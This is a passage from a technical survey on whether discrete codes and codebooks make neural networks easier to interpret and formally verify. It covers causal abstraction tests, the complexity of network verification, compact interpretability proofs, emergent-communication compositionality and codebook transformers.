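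Arithmetic offers a more plausible case. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so using a variable for carrying the one. If it did, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations did not find such a variable, but swaps like this worked well when Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible linear map. However, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and another, at right angles to it, changed the answer by ten. Deleting both directions from the layer lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use this feature to add, though it is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

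### What a fixed codebook changes

A codebook removes some of this freedom. An analyst chooses an alignment map after training, but the codebook lookup is part of the network and determines what later layers receive. Swapping one code for another can therefore change the network's behavior, unlike swapping the labels in a connectionist's diagram.

A small codebook can also break the theorem's assumption that different inputs have different hidden states. Suppose $L_1$ in the adding network can pass on only 19 codes, one for each possible value of $x + y$ from 0 to 18. The inputs (1, 5, 3) and (2, 4, 3) then share a code. No map, however complex, can recover $x$ from that code, so an algorithm that stores $x$ at $L_1$ will fail the test. This protection works only if the codebook limits the information that gets through. The grid of image codes, with $2^{9216}$ configurations, is large enough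 to give every picture its own, and a network with a route around the codebook could use it to carry the missing information.

Even a system with no continuous quantities leaves open what its codes mean. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that takes two shapes and two faces and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose it has two on-off codes. The first is on if the shapes match. The circuit computes the second directly from all four inputs, turning it on if the answer is yes, and copies it to the output. An analyst can still read the two codes together as a statement about the faces, which match if the codes agree and differ if they don't.

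This reading is correct for every input and passes the interchange test, even though the first code has no effect on the output. If the shapes match and the faces match, both codes are on. To swap in "the faces differ" from another input, the analyst leaves the first code on and turns the second off. The circuit then outputs no, as it would if it compared the shapes, compared the faces and then compared the two results. But the circuit never compares the two results, so an engineer who found a fault in the comparison of shapes and corrected the first code would not change any answer.

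*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a system represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own separate part of the system. This excludes the misleading reading of the circuit, because neither code alone shows whether the faces match. Codes are natural units for this stricter test, which is an advantage over continuous states. But training has to produce codes that each carry one meaning, and experimenters have to establish this by swapping codes in actual networks.

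Even then, the label may give the state the wrong meaning. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. On its training pictures, the delivery robot's code 1 meets the first two conditions for both obstacles and dim light. Swapping the code from one of those pictures into another makes the robot brake or drive on much as we would expect under either label, so the interchange test can't show which label is right unless it includes a picture such as the crate at noon.

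## What finite states do to the cost of proof

An interchange test covers only the inputs that experimenters try, while a proof has to cover every possible input. In the worst case, having finitely many states doesn't make the proof easier, even though a computer can list them.

### The reachability problem

Most network verifiers work on the reachability problem, which is whether any input that meets one condition can make the network produce an output that meets another. The output condition usually describes a failure. In the aircraft example, an engineer would check whether any position of another aircraft on the left leads to an output other than "turn right". If none does, the property holds.

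In the standard version, the conditions are linear inequalities and the network consists of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies $\mathrm{relu}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces a negative total with zero. A unit is on if its total is positive and off otherwise.

Take a network with one input $x$ and two units, which outputs $\mathrm{relu}(x-1) - \mathrm{relu}(x-2)$. We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 for $x$ between 0 and 3 by checking each combination of units being on or off. If both units are off, the output is 0. If only the first is on, $x$ lies between 1 and 2 and the output is $x - 1$, which is at most 1. If both are on, the output is 1. The second unit cannot be on while the first is off, so these are the only cases.

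Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and the question becomes whether any numbers satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty is that the number of on-off patterns doubles with each added unit, so a well-known collision-avoidance network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

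If the failure is possible, a correct guess of the pattern is easy to confirm with one linear program. Reachability is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is also at least as hard as anything in NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) goes through the proof, which turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a network. 3SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)". Every problem in NP can be translated into 3SAT, and therefore into a reachability problem.

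The network uses 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not $x$" becomes $1 - x$. If $s$ is the sum of the three terms in one bracket, $\mathrm{relu}(s) - \mathrm{relu}(s-1)$ is 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. Adding the results for all $n$ brackets, subtracting $n - 1$ and applying relu gives 1 only if every bracket is true. Another part of the network outputs zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the output condition requires this part to be zero. A fast method for reachability would therefore also solve 3SAT fast, and nobody has found a method that does. Problems in NP that are at least as hard as 3SAT are called NP-complete.

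The problem is hard because the values must be discrete. If fractions were allowed, setting every input to ½ would make each bracket's sum 1.5 and its result 1, so every formula would pass. Alsmann and colleagues point out the same pattern in linear programs, which are easy with continuous variables but NP-complete when some variables must be whole numbers.

### Networks that run on a few bits

Engineers often quantise networks so that they need less memory and computation, for example by storing each number in 8 bits. Quantising rounds each number separately, while a codebook replaces a whole vector with an entry from a fixed list. Both methods leave finitely many states.

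In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than idealised ones with exact numbers.

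The proof encodes formulas of the form "for every a there is a b such that ...". A formula with $k$ "for every" variables has $2^k$ cases, and the network handles them all at once using numbers that are $2^k$ bits long, with one bit for each case. This works because the length of the numbers is written in ordinary decimal notation as part of the problem, so seven digits are enough to call for numbers 1,000,000 bits long. The same method can't be used on a network that stores its weights in 8 bits.

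Alsmann and colleagues worked out which cases the PSPACE result covers. It applies when the network's weights are exact fractions, the arithmetic in which to run it is described separately, and the specification is about bits. If the weights already belong to the finite arithmetic, verification is NP-complete for both kinds of specification, because one can guess an input, run the network and check the output.

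| Network and arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions throughout | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already in the finite arithmetic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, separate fixed-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, separate floating-point arithmetic with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
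| Exact weights, any separate floating-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is an even larger class, in which just checking a solution may take exponential time. Alsmann and colleagues say the richer specifications, not quantisation, cause the jump from NP to PSPACE, but their own results show that the jump requires both the bit-level specification and the separate arithmetic. For a network whose precision is already fixed, quantisation does not change how hard verification is by this measure.

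The measure describes the worst case, and real networks can be much easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 problems about the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. A bound on a unit's total often shows that the unit is always on or always off for the inputs in question, so the tools did not have to go through all $2^{300}$ patterns.

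### Exact arithmetic and SAT solvers

One practical benefit of discreteness is that a proof can cover the arithmetic the machine actually uses. Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Henzinger and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who exploited rounding to fool a network that a verifier had proved robust. The competition has the same problem on a small scale. Its organisers check each claimed counterexample by running the network on one fixed version of the software, and they acknowledge that a borderline case might give a different result elsewhere.

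Ordinary floating-point numbers are finite too, but exact reasoning about them is extremely slow. Numbers with few bits make it feasible. Henzinger and colleagues checked whether small changes to the pixels could change the answer of a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. They settled all 99 cases in which each pixel could change by at most one unit, and 54 of 97 in which it could change by up to four. The previous encoding, with the same underlying solver, had settled 92 of the one-unit cases and 1 of the four-unit cases.

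Binarised networks go further and allow each unit only the values 0 and 1. Their weights are 1 or −1, and a unit is on when its weighted sum plus a whole-number constant is at least zero. For example, a unit that computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1 \geq 0$ is on when at least two of "$x_1$", "$x_2$" and "not $x_3$" are true. The whole network then becomes a logical formula, which engineers can give to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

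In the standard format, the formula for a network of a few hundred units can have millions of variables and clauses. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) reports that, for a network with 2,352 inputs and three layers of 1,000 units, the plain encoding ran out of memory, while one that reused sums shared between units took just under ten minutes. In those cases the solver found an input with the property being checked, but proving that no such input exists can be much harder.

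*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that works directly with the units' threshold rules. The solver also writes out a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks. On 125 problems with no counterexample, this method produced checked proofs for 124, compared with 77 for the best alternative. The checker also exposed a bug in the solver that conventional testing had trouble catching.

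Finite inputs also let researchers count failures. People expect a trained network to have some adversarial inputs, so learning that one exists may not tell them much. Yang and colleagues estimated the number of adversarial inputs to within a factor of 1.8, with at least 80% confidence, and certified the estimate for 86% of their problems.

Tools for continuous networks have handled larger models. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. But many problems covered only small changes to a single image. For example, the problems for image transformers, which had two or three layers, let each pixel change by 1/255 of its range. On a set of problems chosen partly for difficulty, the winner settled 63%. Checkable proofs like those of Yang and colleagues matter because eight of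 the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The competition also included three binarised networks for recognising traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. The only one with purely binary parameters recognised 81.5% of German signs, while the other two, which kept some real-valued parameters, recognised 95.3% and 96.5%. Those two also received larger images, so the real-valued parameters may not explain the whole gap.

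All of these proofs are about inputs and outputs. The formula given to a SAT solver includes every hidden unit, but the proof would be just as valid if none of the units meant anything.

### Counting states and avoiding the count

To prove something about the internal process, one could simply list the internal states. Suppose a network's memory consists of three units that can each take the value 0, 1 or 2. It has $3^3 = 27$ states. With 64 units it has

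$$3^{64} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{30},$$

and a computer that visited a billion states per second would need about 100 trillion years. Coarser values don't solve this. If the 64 units held 8-bit numbers, there would be about $1.3 \times 10^{154}$ states, so cutting each unit to three values removes 124 orders of magnitude and still leaves far too many. Some agents are small enough to check exhaustively, but anything larger needs a proof that avoids visiting each state.

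When a system is made of separate parts, assume-guarantee reasoning can prove a property of the whole by checking each part under the assumption that its neighbours satisfy the property. Suppose 64 units form a ring, and each computes its next value from its own value and that of its left neighbour. All start at 0, the value 2 means a fault, and we want to prove that no unit ever reaches it. For each unit, we check that if the unit and its left neighbour are both at 0 or 1, the unit's next value is also 0 or 1. This takes four cases per unit, or 256 in all. Since every unit starts below 2 and each step keeps it there, the proof covers runs of any length. If all the units share one rule, four cases are enough for a ring of any size.

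If every unit read all 64 units instead, the same check could involve $2^{64}$ cases per unit. In many networks, each unit does read the whole layer before it, and discretising the units doesn't change this. Training a network to use fewer connections can help, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that sped up the verification of binarised networks this way. When a unit computes a weighted sum, a verifier can also avoid checking every case by assuming the worst value for each term. This is quick, but those values may never occur together.

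The ring has a similar problem. Suppose a unit moves to 2 when it and its neighbour are both at 1, but two neighbours are never at 1 at the same time. No fault can occur, yet the check fails because it tracks each unit's possible values separately, not which pairs of values occur together. The prover then needs a stronger claim about neighbouring units and a longer proof.

### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

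In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in 151 small transformers they had trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They set out to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. The models took discrete inputs but had continuous internal states.

The models used a simple method. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each item in the input gets. In these models, it gave larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and the models then copied the number with the most weight.

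With four numbers and 64 options for each, there are 16.8 million possible inputs, and a proof can run the model on all of them. Gross and colleagues found a shortcut in the way attention works. Suppose the input is 3, 17, 40, 9. Attention averages the contributions of these numbers, so if the model answers 40 when 3 is the only other number besides the final 9, and also when 17 is, then it answers 40 when both are present. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which makes the bound somewhat less accurate.

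Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for which member is present.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

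The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter than the one in the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof required knowing how the model's parts interact, but it did not require making the internal states discrete. The bounds also depended on how accurate that knowledge was. Some of the proofs replaced the attention pattern with a simpler one that depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to this simple pattern.

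The main obstacle was the accumulation of small unexplained errors. Suppose a proof ignores 100 small terms, each of which could shift the result by 0.01 in either direction. If the terms are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that can't show this cancellation must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they separately simplified each of the matrices that together determine attention. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the resulting bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

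Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers on a clock face, and gives a formal account of a layer of ReLU units that earlier explanations had left as a black box. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of four objects. Its new explanation of the mechanism gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations had.

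That comparison matters because two earlier research teams explained the same kind of network in incompatible ways, and both explanations looked valid. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this case and presents compact proofs as a promising way to judge between explanations, though Jaburi had contributed to one of the original proofs. Judging explanations by proof length also penalizes the complex alignment maps that can match any algorithm to a network, because the proof has to cover the map too.

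Discrete codes might help with accumulating errors, although Gross and colleagues did not try them. Suppose each activation is replaced by the nearest of two codes, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). An activation of (0.8, 0.3) becomes A, even after any error of length less than 0.35. The next layer receives exactly (1, 0) either way, so the error disappears. But an error of about 0.014 can make (0.51, 0.49) become B instead of A, which turns a tiny error into a large one. A proof would have to show that no input covered by the specification brings an activation that close to the boundary between the codes.

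## Experiments on whether discrete messages become compositional

To test whether training gives each code one meaning, researchers have had two networks play a communication game. The sender receives an object, such as a red circle, and produces a short string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver gets only the string and must reconstruct the object. Training rewards correct reconstructions, and nobody assigns meanings to the symbols in advance. If a discrete channel were enough to make messages compositional, we would expect one symbol to come to mean red and another to mean circle, instead of only the whole string having a meaning.

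Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe an early experiment in which two networks learned to communicate about pictures of roughly 500 kinds of object. The networks then did nearly as well with blobs of random noise, so their symbols probably referred to shallow visual properties rather than to objects such as dogs or cars.

### Two ways to score a code

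Suppose the objects come in three colours and three shapes, each numbered 0, 1 and 2. A regular code sends the colour and then the shape, so a green triangle is 12. A scrambled code, taken from Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, sends colour minus shape and then colour plus shape, counting in a circle so that 3 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 2:

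| | Circle (0) | Square (1) | Triangle (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0) | 00 | 21 | 12 |
| Green (1) | 11 | 02 | 20 |
| Blue (2) | 22 | 10 | 01 |

All nine messages differ, so a receiver can reconstruct every object perfectly from either code.

Topographic similarity measures whether similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, we count the attributes that differ and the edits needed to turn one message into the other, then correlate the two counts. In the regular code the counts are always equal, so the score is 1. In the scrambled code, a red circle (00) and a red square (21) share a colour but no symbols, while a red circle and a green square (02) share a symbol but no attributes. All 36 pairs follow this pattern, so the score is −1.

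Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in the message is about a single attribute. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, define it for messages of $L$ symbols as

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j; a_j) - I(s_j; b_j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

Here $H(s_j)$ is the information that the symbol in position $j$ carries, $I(s_j; a_j)$ is how much of it is about the attribute that the symbol reveals most about, and $I(s_j; b_j)$ is how much is about the attribute it reveals second most about. In the regular code, the first symbol carries 1.58 bits, all about colour, so its term is (1.58 − 0)/1.58 = 1. The second symbol does the same for shape, and the score is 1. In the scrambled code, a 0 in the first position could mean a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. This leaves every colour and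 every shape equally likely, and the score is 0.

If we leave the blue triangle out of training, we can see why regular codes should generalise better. Its regular message is 22, and the receiver has already learned from other objects that 2 means blue in the first position and triangle in the second. Its scrambled message is 01, which the receiver can decode only if it has learned that the colour is twice the sum of the symbols, again counting in a circle.

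### Accurate codes without clean parts

Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent networks, which process a string one symbol at a time, on objects with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. They held back 10% of the combinations for testing. For objects with two attributes, the networks got none of the new combinations right when each attribute had ten values, but nearly all of them right when each had 100.

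The accurate codes were often not very compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues compared accuracy with three compositionality scores in 141 settings and found a significant correlation for at least one score in only four. With about ten runs per setting, they could have detected only a strong correlation. But they also looked closely at one setting with many successful runs, where codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects had positional disentanglement scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.72.

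One of the tidier codes used three symbols for two attributes. The third symbol alone identified one attribute 89% of the time, and the second identified the other 68% of the time. The first was nearly useless by itself but resolved the remaining ambiguities, bringing both figures to 100%. In another code, which also generalised almost perfectly, no single symbol identified either attribute more than 8% of the time. To see how the receiver handles one attribute in that code, an inspector would have to check 10,000 whole messages instead of 100 symbols.

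Codes with high positional disentanglement, however, usually generalised well. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on this measure, 90% reached more than 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with only 11% of those that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that positional compositionality is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation.

Kharitonov and Baroni argued that a code's usefulness depends on the task. They wrote the sender's code by hand, using the regular and scrambled codes above with 31 values per attribute, and trained only the receiver. The receiver had to output either the original attributes, their scrambled combinations, or some other arithmetic mixture of them. With one common type of recurrent network, the accuracy on new objects was:

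| What the receiver must output | Regular code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| The original attributes | 97% | 8% |
| The scrambled combinations | 6% | 97% |
| Another mixture | 0% | 0% |

In another experiment, the messages encoded the coordinates of a point on a plane, either directly or after a 45-degree rotation. The rotated code mixes the two coordinates, just as the rotated hidden state mixed redness with roundness, but the receiver learned equally well from both codes.

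A code may therefore have cleanly separated parts that do not match the properties a verifier wants to check. If training rewards the scrambled combinations, a network may well develop one symbol for each combination. A specification about colour would then involve every symbol in the message.

### The dispute after 2020

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, objected that the earlier test was too easy. With 90% of the combinations in training, a network encounters each value alongside dozens of others. They restricted one value, 0, to the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) in training, then tested the networks on all its other combinations. The original networks got almost none of these right, although they got 91% of the ordinary new objects right. Networks with a modified attention mechanism averaged 42% on the combinations with 0, and their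 codes had higher positional disentanglement (0.71 compared with 0.32). No run generalised with low scores on both positional disentanglement and topographic similarity, and they concluded that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation.

The two groups of networks had different designs, which may have caused both the tidier codes and the better generalisation. Another experiment by Auersperger and Pecina suggests that the design matters even when the code is fixed. They trained receivers on a hand-written code in which each value always had the same symbol. The modified receiver was right about the rare value every time, while the original one averaged 44%. A network can therefore fail to use the parts of a code even when they are consistent, which is why Fodor and Pylyshyn required both constituents and operations that are sensitive to them.

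Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, questions the scores because natural languages would do badly on them. English has near-synonyms such as "loves" and "adores", "bank" has several meanings, and "went" combines an action with its tense. Conklin trained networks to communicate sentences made from 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects, and measured this kind of variation on a scale from 0 for a perfectly regular code to 1 for a random one. The codes averaged between 0.50 and 0.69, yet the networks got about 97% of ordinary new sentences right and 73% to 82% in a harder test. More regular codes generalised better early in training, but this relationship later disappeared. Conklin concludes that the codes are compositional and that the older scores measured regularity.

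This conclusion depends partly on Conklin's definition, which counts a code as compositional if it generalises. Even if that is right, someone trying to prove things about a network would still want regularity. If a symbol means "red" in some messages and "square" in others, a proof about red objects has to handle each context separately. In the wider dispute, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) attributes the missing correlation to a fault in topographic similarity, while *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that studies still report different relationships between structure and generalisation.

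*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) instead defines compositionality through compression. Its score is the length of the shortest program that lists all the objects, $K(Z)$, divided by the length of the shortest program that does so given the messages, $K(Z \mid W)$. If a code assigns messages arbitrarily, the second program needs a lookup table about as long as the list of objects, so the score is about 1. If each symbol contributes independently, a short dictionary of symbols is enough, and the score is much higher.

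The scrambled code is highly compositional by this definition when there are many values, because a line of arithmetic decodes it. But nobody can compute the shortest program, so Elmoznino and colleagues estimate its length from how quickly a neural network learns to predict the objects from the messages. This estimate would probably miss the rule, since the network reached only 8% on the scrambled code, though a person who knew the rule could still use it in a proof.

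### What encourages networks to reuse parts

When Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks on a similar game in the usual way, the resulting codes scored 1, the lowest possible value. The score rose when they periodically reset the networks and trained the new ones on the previous generation's messages. This method is called iterated learning, and the usual explanation is that simple codes survive it because new learners pick them up more easily. Chaabouni and colleagues found evidence for that explanation when they trained new receivers on existing codes. Positional disentanglement correlated with both learning speed (0.87) and accuracy on new objects (0.80). *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes a similar experiment with language models, in which signals that at first named whole objects gained structure over the generations. It also cites the view that the pressure to be easy to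 learn works only when signals must also tell objects apart.

Limiting capacity can also help messages become compositional. Conklin's networks with smaller hidden layers developed more regular codes, though they did not generalise significantly better. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which the networks used one symbol per attribute value only after researchers sharply reduced the vocabulary and removed one network's memory.

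A codebook that is just large enough to give each object its own message may stop a network from learning, so shrinking the codebook may not give a cleaner code. In the settings where Chaabouni and colleagues found good generalisation, the networks needed on average at least 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects to learn the training examples, even though a perfectly regular code would need no spare messages.

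Researchers can also design the training procedure to encourage compositionality. In *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), networks first learned a codebook of basic concepts in a game with several target images, then combined those concepts to describe new images. In some cases the second step needed no further training.

### One code or a sequence of codes

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks, and the symbols passed only once, from one network to another. The sender and receiver together are like a single network with one discrete bottleneck and continuous computation on either side, whereas someone verifying a model's reasoning would want discrete steps inside it.

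Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, come closer to this. Their model receives two pictures and infers a sequence of codes that turns one into the other. It chooses a code, a shared network applies it to the current state, and the process repeats. In one task, an object moves around a 10 by 10 grid in up to three steps, and the model is not given the steps. For comparison, they also trained models that had to describe the whole change with one discrete code or one continuous vector.

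The test was to infer the codes from one pair of pictures and apply them to a different starting picture. The models had trained on a third of the possible combinations of moves, and a perfect score is 1:

| Description of the change | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discrete code | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One continuous vector | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
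| Sequence of discrete codes | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 |

Like a phrase book, the model with one discrete code had no entry for a new combination. The continuous vector often reproduced the picture it came from but failed on any other starting picture, so it had probably stored the answer rather than the moves.

Letting the model use a sequence did not produce reusable codes by itself, so Baek and colleagues also trained it to keep its explanations short and to keep each intermediate state close to one that a real picture would produce. Without the requirement on intermediate states, every score fell to zero. When they pushed too hard for short explanations in a version with 36 codes, the model used single codes for whole combinations of moves, and its score on new combinations dropped from 0.976 to 0.160.

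The states between the codes were still continuous vectors. Proving that a certain code always moves the object left would require verifying the network that applies it. The model also had difficulty choosing long sequences. In a task where it had to explain one number as a multiple of another, its score on sequences of four to six multiplications was 0.038. Sampling many candidate sequences and taking the most common one raised this to 0.524.

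Sequences of codes also work for photographs. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) represent an image by 32, 128 or 512 tokens, and a second network generates a picture from them. Longer sequences with smaller vocabularies gave better pictures. They combine two images by picking each token at random from one or the other. Mixing a komondor, a dog with a corded coat, and a plate of carbonara produced a variety of dogs with fur like pasta. The mixtures scored 13.2 on a measure of diversity, compared with 9.6 for pictures made by averaging two continuous representations. The comparison gives the tokens an advantage, because random mixing gives a new code each time while averaging always gives the same vector.

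Lavoie and colleagues show that tokens from different images can work together, but they don't show that any one token stands for fur or pasta. For the grid, Baek and colleagues could compare the learned codes with the four moves they had programmed. Positional disentanglement also requires a list of the true attributes, which nobody has for photographs. Topographic similarity needs only a measure of distance between objects, but *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) points out that it does not show which symbol corresponds to which concept.

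## Networks trained to compute with discrete codes or readable programs

In a communication game, only the messages between the networks are discrete. Researchers have also tried to make a network's own computation discrete. One approach passes each component's output through a codebook but leaves the component's internal computation unchanged. A stricter approach also restricts what each component can compute, so that a program can replace the whole network.

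### Codebooks throughout a transformer

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which work on each token separately. Each component adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum available to all later components. Tamkin and colleagues took trained transformers and put codebooks on the outputs of the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks or both, just before those outputs are added to the vector. They then continued training to let the networks adapt.

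Their codebooks can pass on several codes at once. The network compares the activation $a$ with each code $c_i$ by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them, and passes on the sum of the $k$ most similar codes:

$$a \rightarrow \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the highest } \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a||c_i|}.$$

With the codes A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), the activation (0.8, 0.3) has similarities of 0.94, 0.35 and −0.91. If $k = 1$, the network passes on A. If $k = 2$, it passes on A + B, or (1, 1), and it would do the same for (0.3, 0.8).

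Tamkin and colleagues first tried this on text whose hidden structure they knew. They generated the text using a machine with 100 states, which can move from each state to ten others with equal probability. The text spells each state as two digits, so the states 18, 00 and 39 become 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. The network must learn which digits belong together and which states may come next. It then generates its own sequences, and its score is the share of its moves that the machine allows. Random guessing would score about 10%.

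| Components with codebooks | Codes active at once | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 128 | 95.8% |

Adding codebooks only to the attention heads barely reduced performance, but the feed-forward blocks in that model still had continuous outputs. When the feed-forward blocks had codebooks too, the network needed many codes at once to perform well. The version in the last row uses 128 of 20,000 codes at a time, which allows more than $10^{334}$ combinations in a single codebook.

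Tamkin and colleagues found codes for particular states in the feed-forward blocks of the model that scored 63.7%. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neurons, with thresholds set to catch each state as often as its code did, averaged 70.5%. Other codes stood for a state together with the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations and only 128 neurons in a block, so the codes separate combinations that have to share neurons.

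They also replaced the feed-forward codes for one state with those for another, much as in an interchange intervention. The network's predictions then shifted almost entirely to what should follow the new state. Replacing the codes in only one layer had much less effect, which suggests that the network stores the current state in several layers.

The codes had clear meanings, and the network used them. But each code was atomic, with no parts that had meanings of their own. The experiment was unlikely to produce compositional codes, because the machine's transitions were random and treating state 40 as similar to state 41 would not have helped the network.

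The largest model Tamkin and colleagues trained this way had 24 layers and 410 million parameters, and learned to predict the next token in Wikipedia articles. With eight codes active in each attention head's codebook, its loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74. The loss is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct token, so the geometric mean of that probability fell by about 28%. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so adding the codebooks raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. With 64 codes active, the loss was 2.55.

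Some codes in this model controlled the topic of its texts. The model normally mentioned football in 7.5% of them, but this rose to 47.5% when the researchers switched on 18 football codes alongside other codes, and to 95% when football codes replaced all the other active codes in the eight codebooks that contained them. However, the researchers had picked these codes by hand, and they say in a post for the Stanford AI Lab that many of the model's codes look uninterpretable at a glance. Even interpretable codes can activate on unexpected words. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting might activate on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

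### What the codebooks leave continuous

Each codebook restricts what one component can add to a token's vector, but none is applied to the running sum. The network for the 100-state machine has four layers, each with four attention heads and one feed-forward block, so it has 20 codebooks. With 10,000 codes in each, there are up to $10^{80}$ possible sums for a token. Later components read the sum, so the effect of one code may depend on which other codes were added.

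The weights that turn one layer's codes into the next layer's are also continuous. Proving that one code always leads to another would require analysing these weights across all the sums that could contain the first code, with the same methods and effort as for any other network.

The Wikipedia model was even less restricted. Its feed-forward blocks had no codebooks and could add any vector to the sum, so information could bypass the codebooks.

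Later researchers have often left the original network unchanged. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used one network to turn a model's layer 8 activations into codes and another to predict its layer 12 activations from those codes. To test whether the codes mattered, they removed the code for the most influential word from the model's representation of a film review. With the language model BERT, a small classifier trained to judge reviews from these representations then got 67% right, compared with 78% when they instead removed a direction found by clustering.

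This shows that the codes pick out information useful for the task, but not that they explain how BERT gets from layer 8 to layer 12. BERT itself never uses the codes, and the network that predicts layer 12 also receives the activations from before the codebook, so it could predict well even if the codes left something out.

### The collapse of a 64-symbol bottleneck

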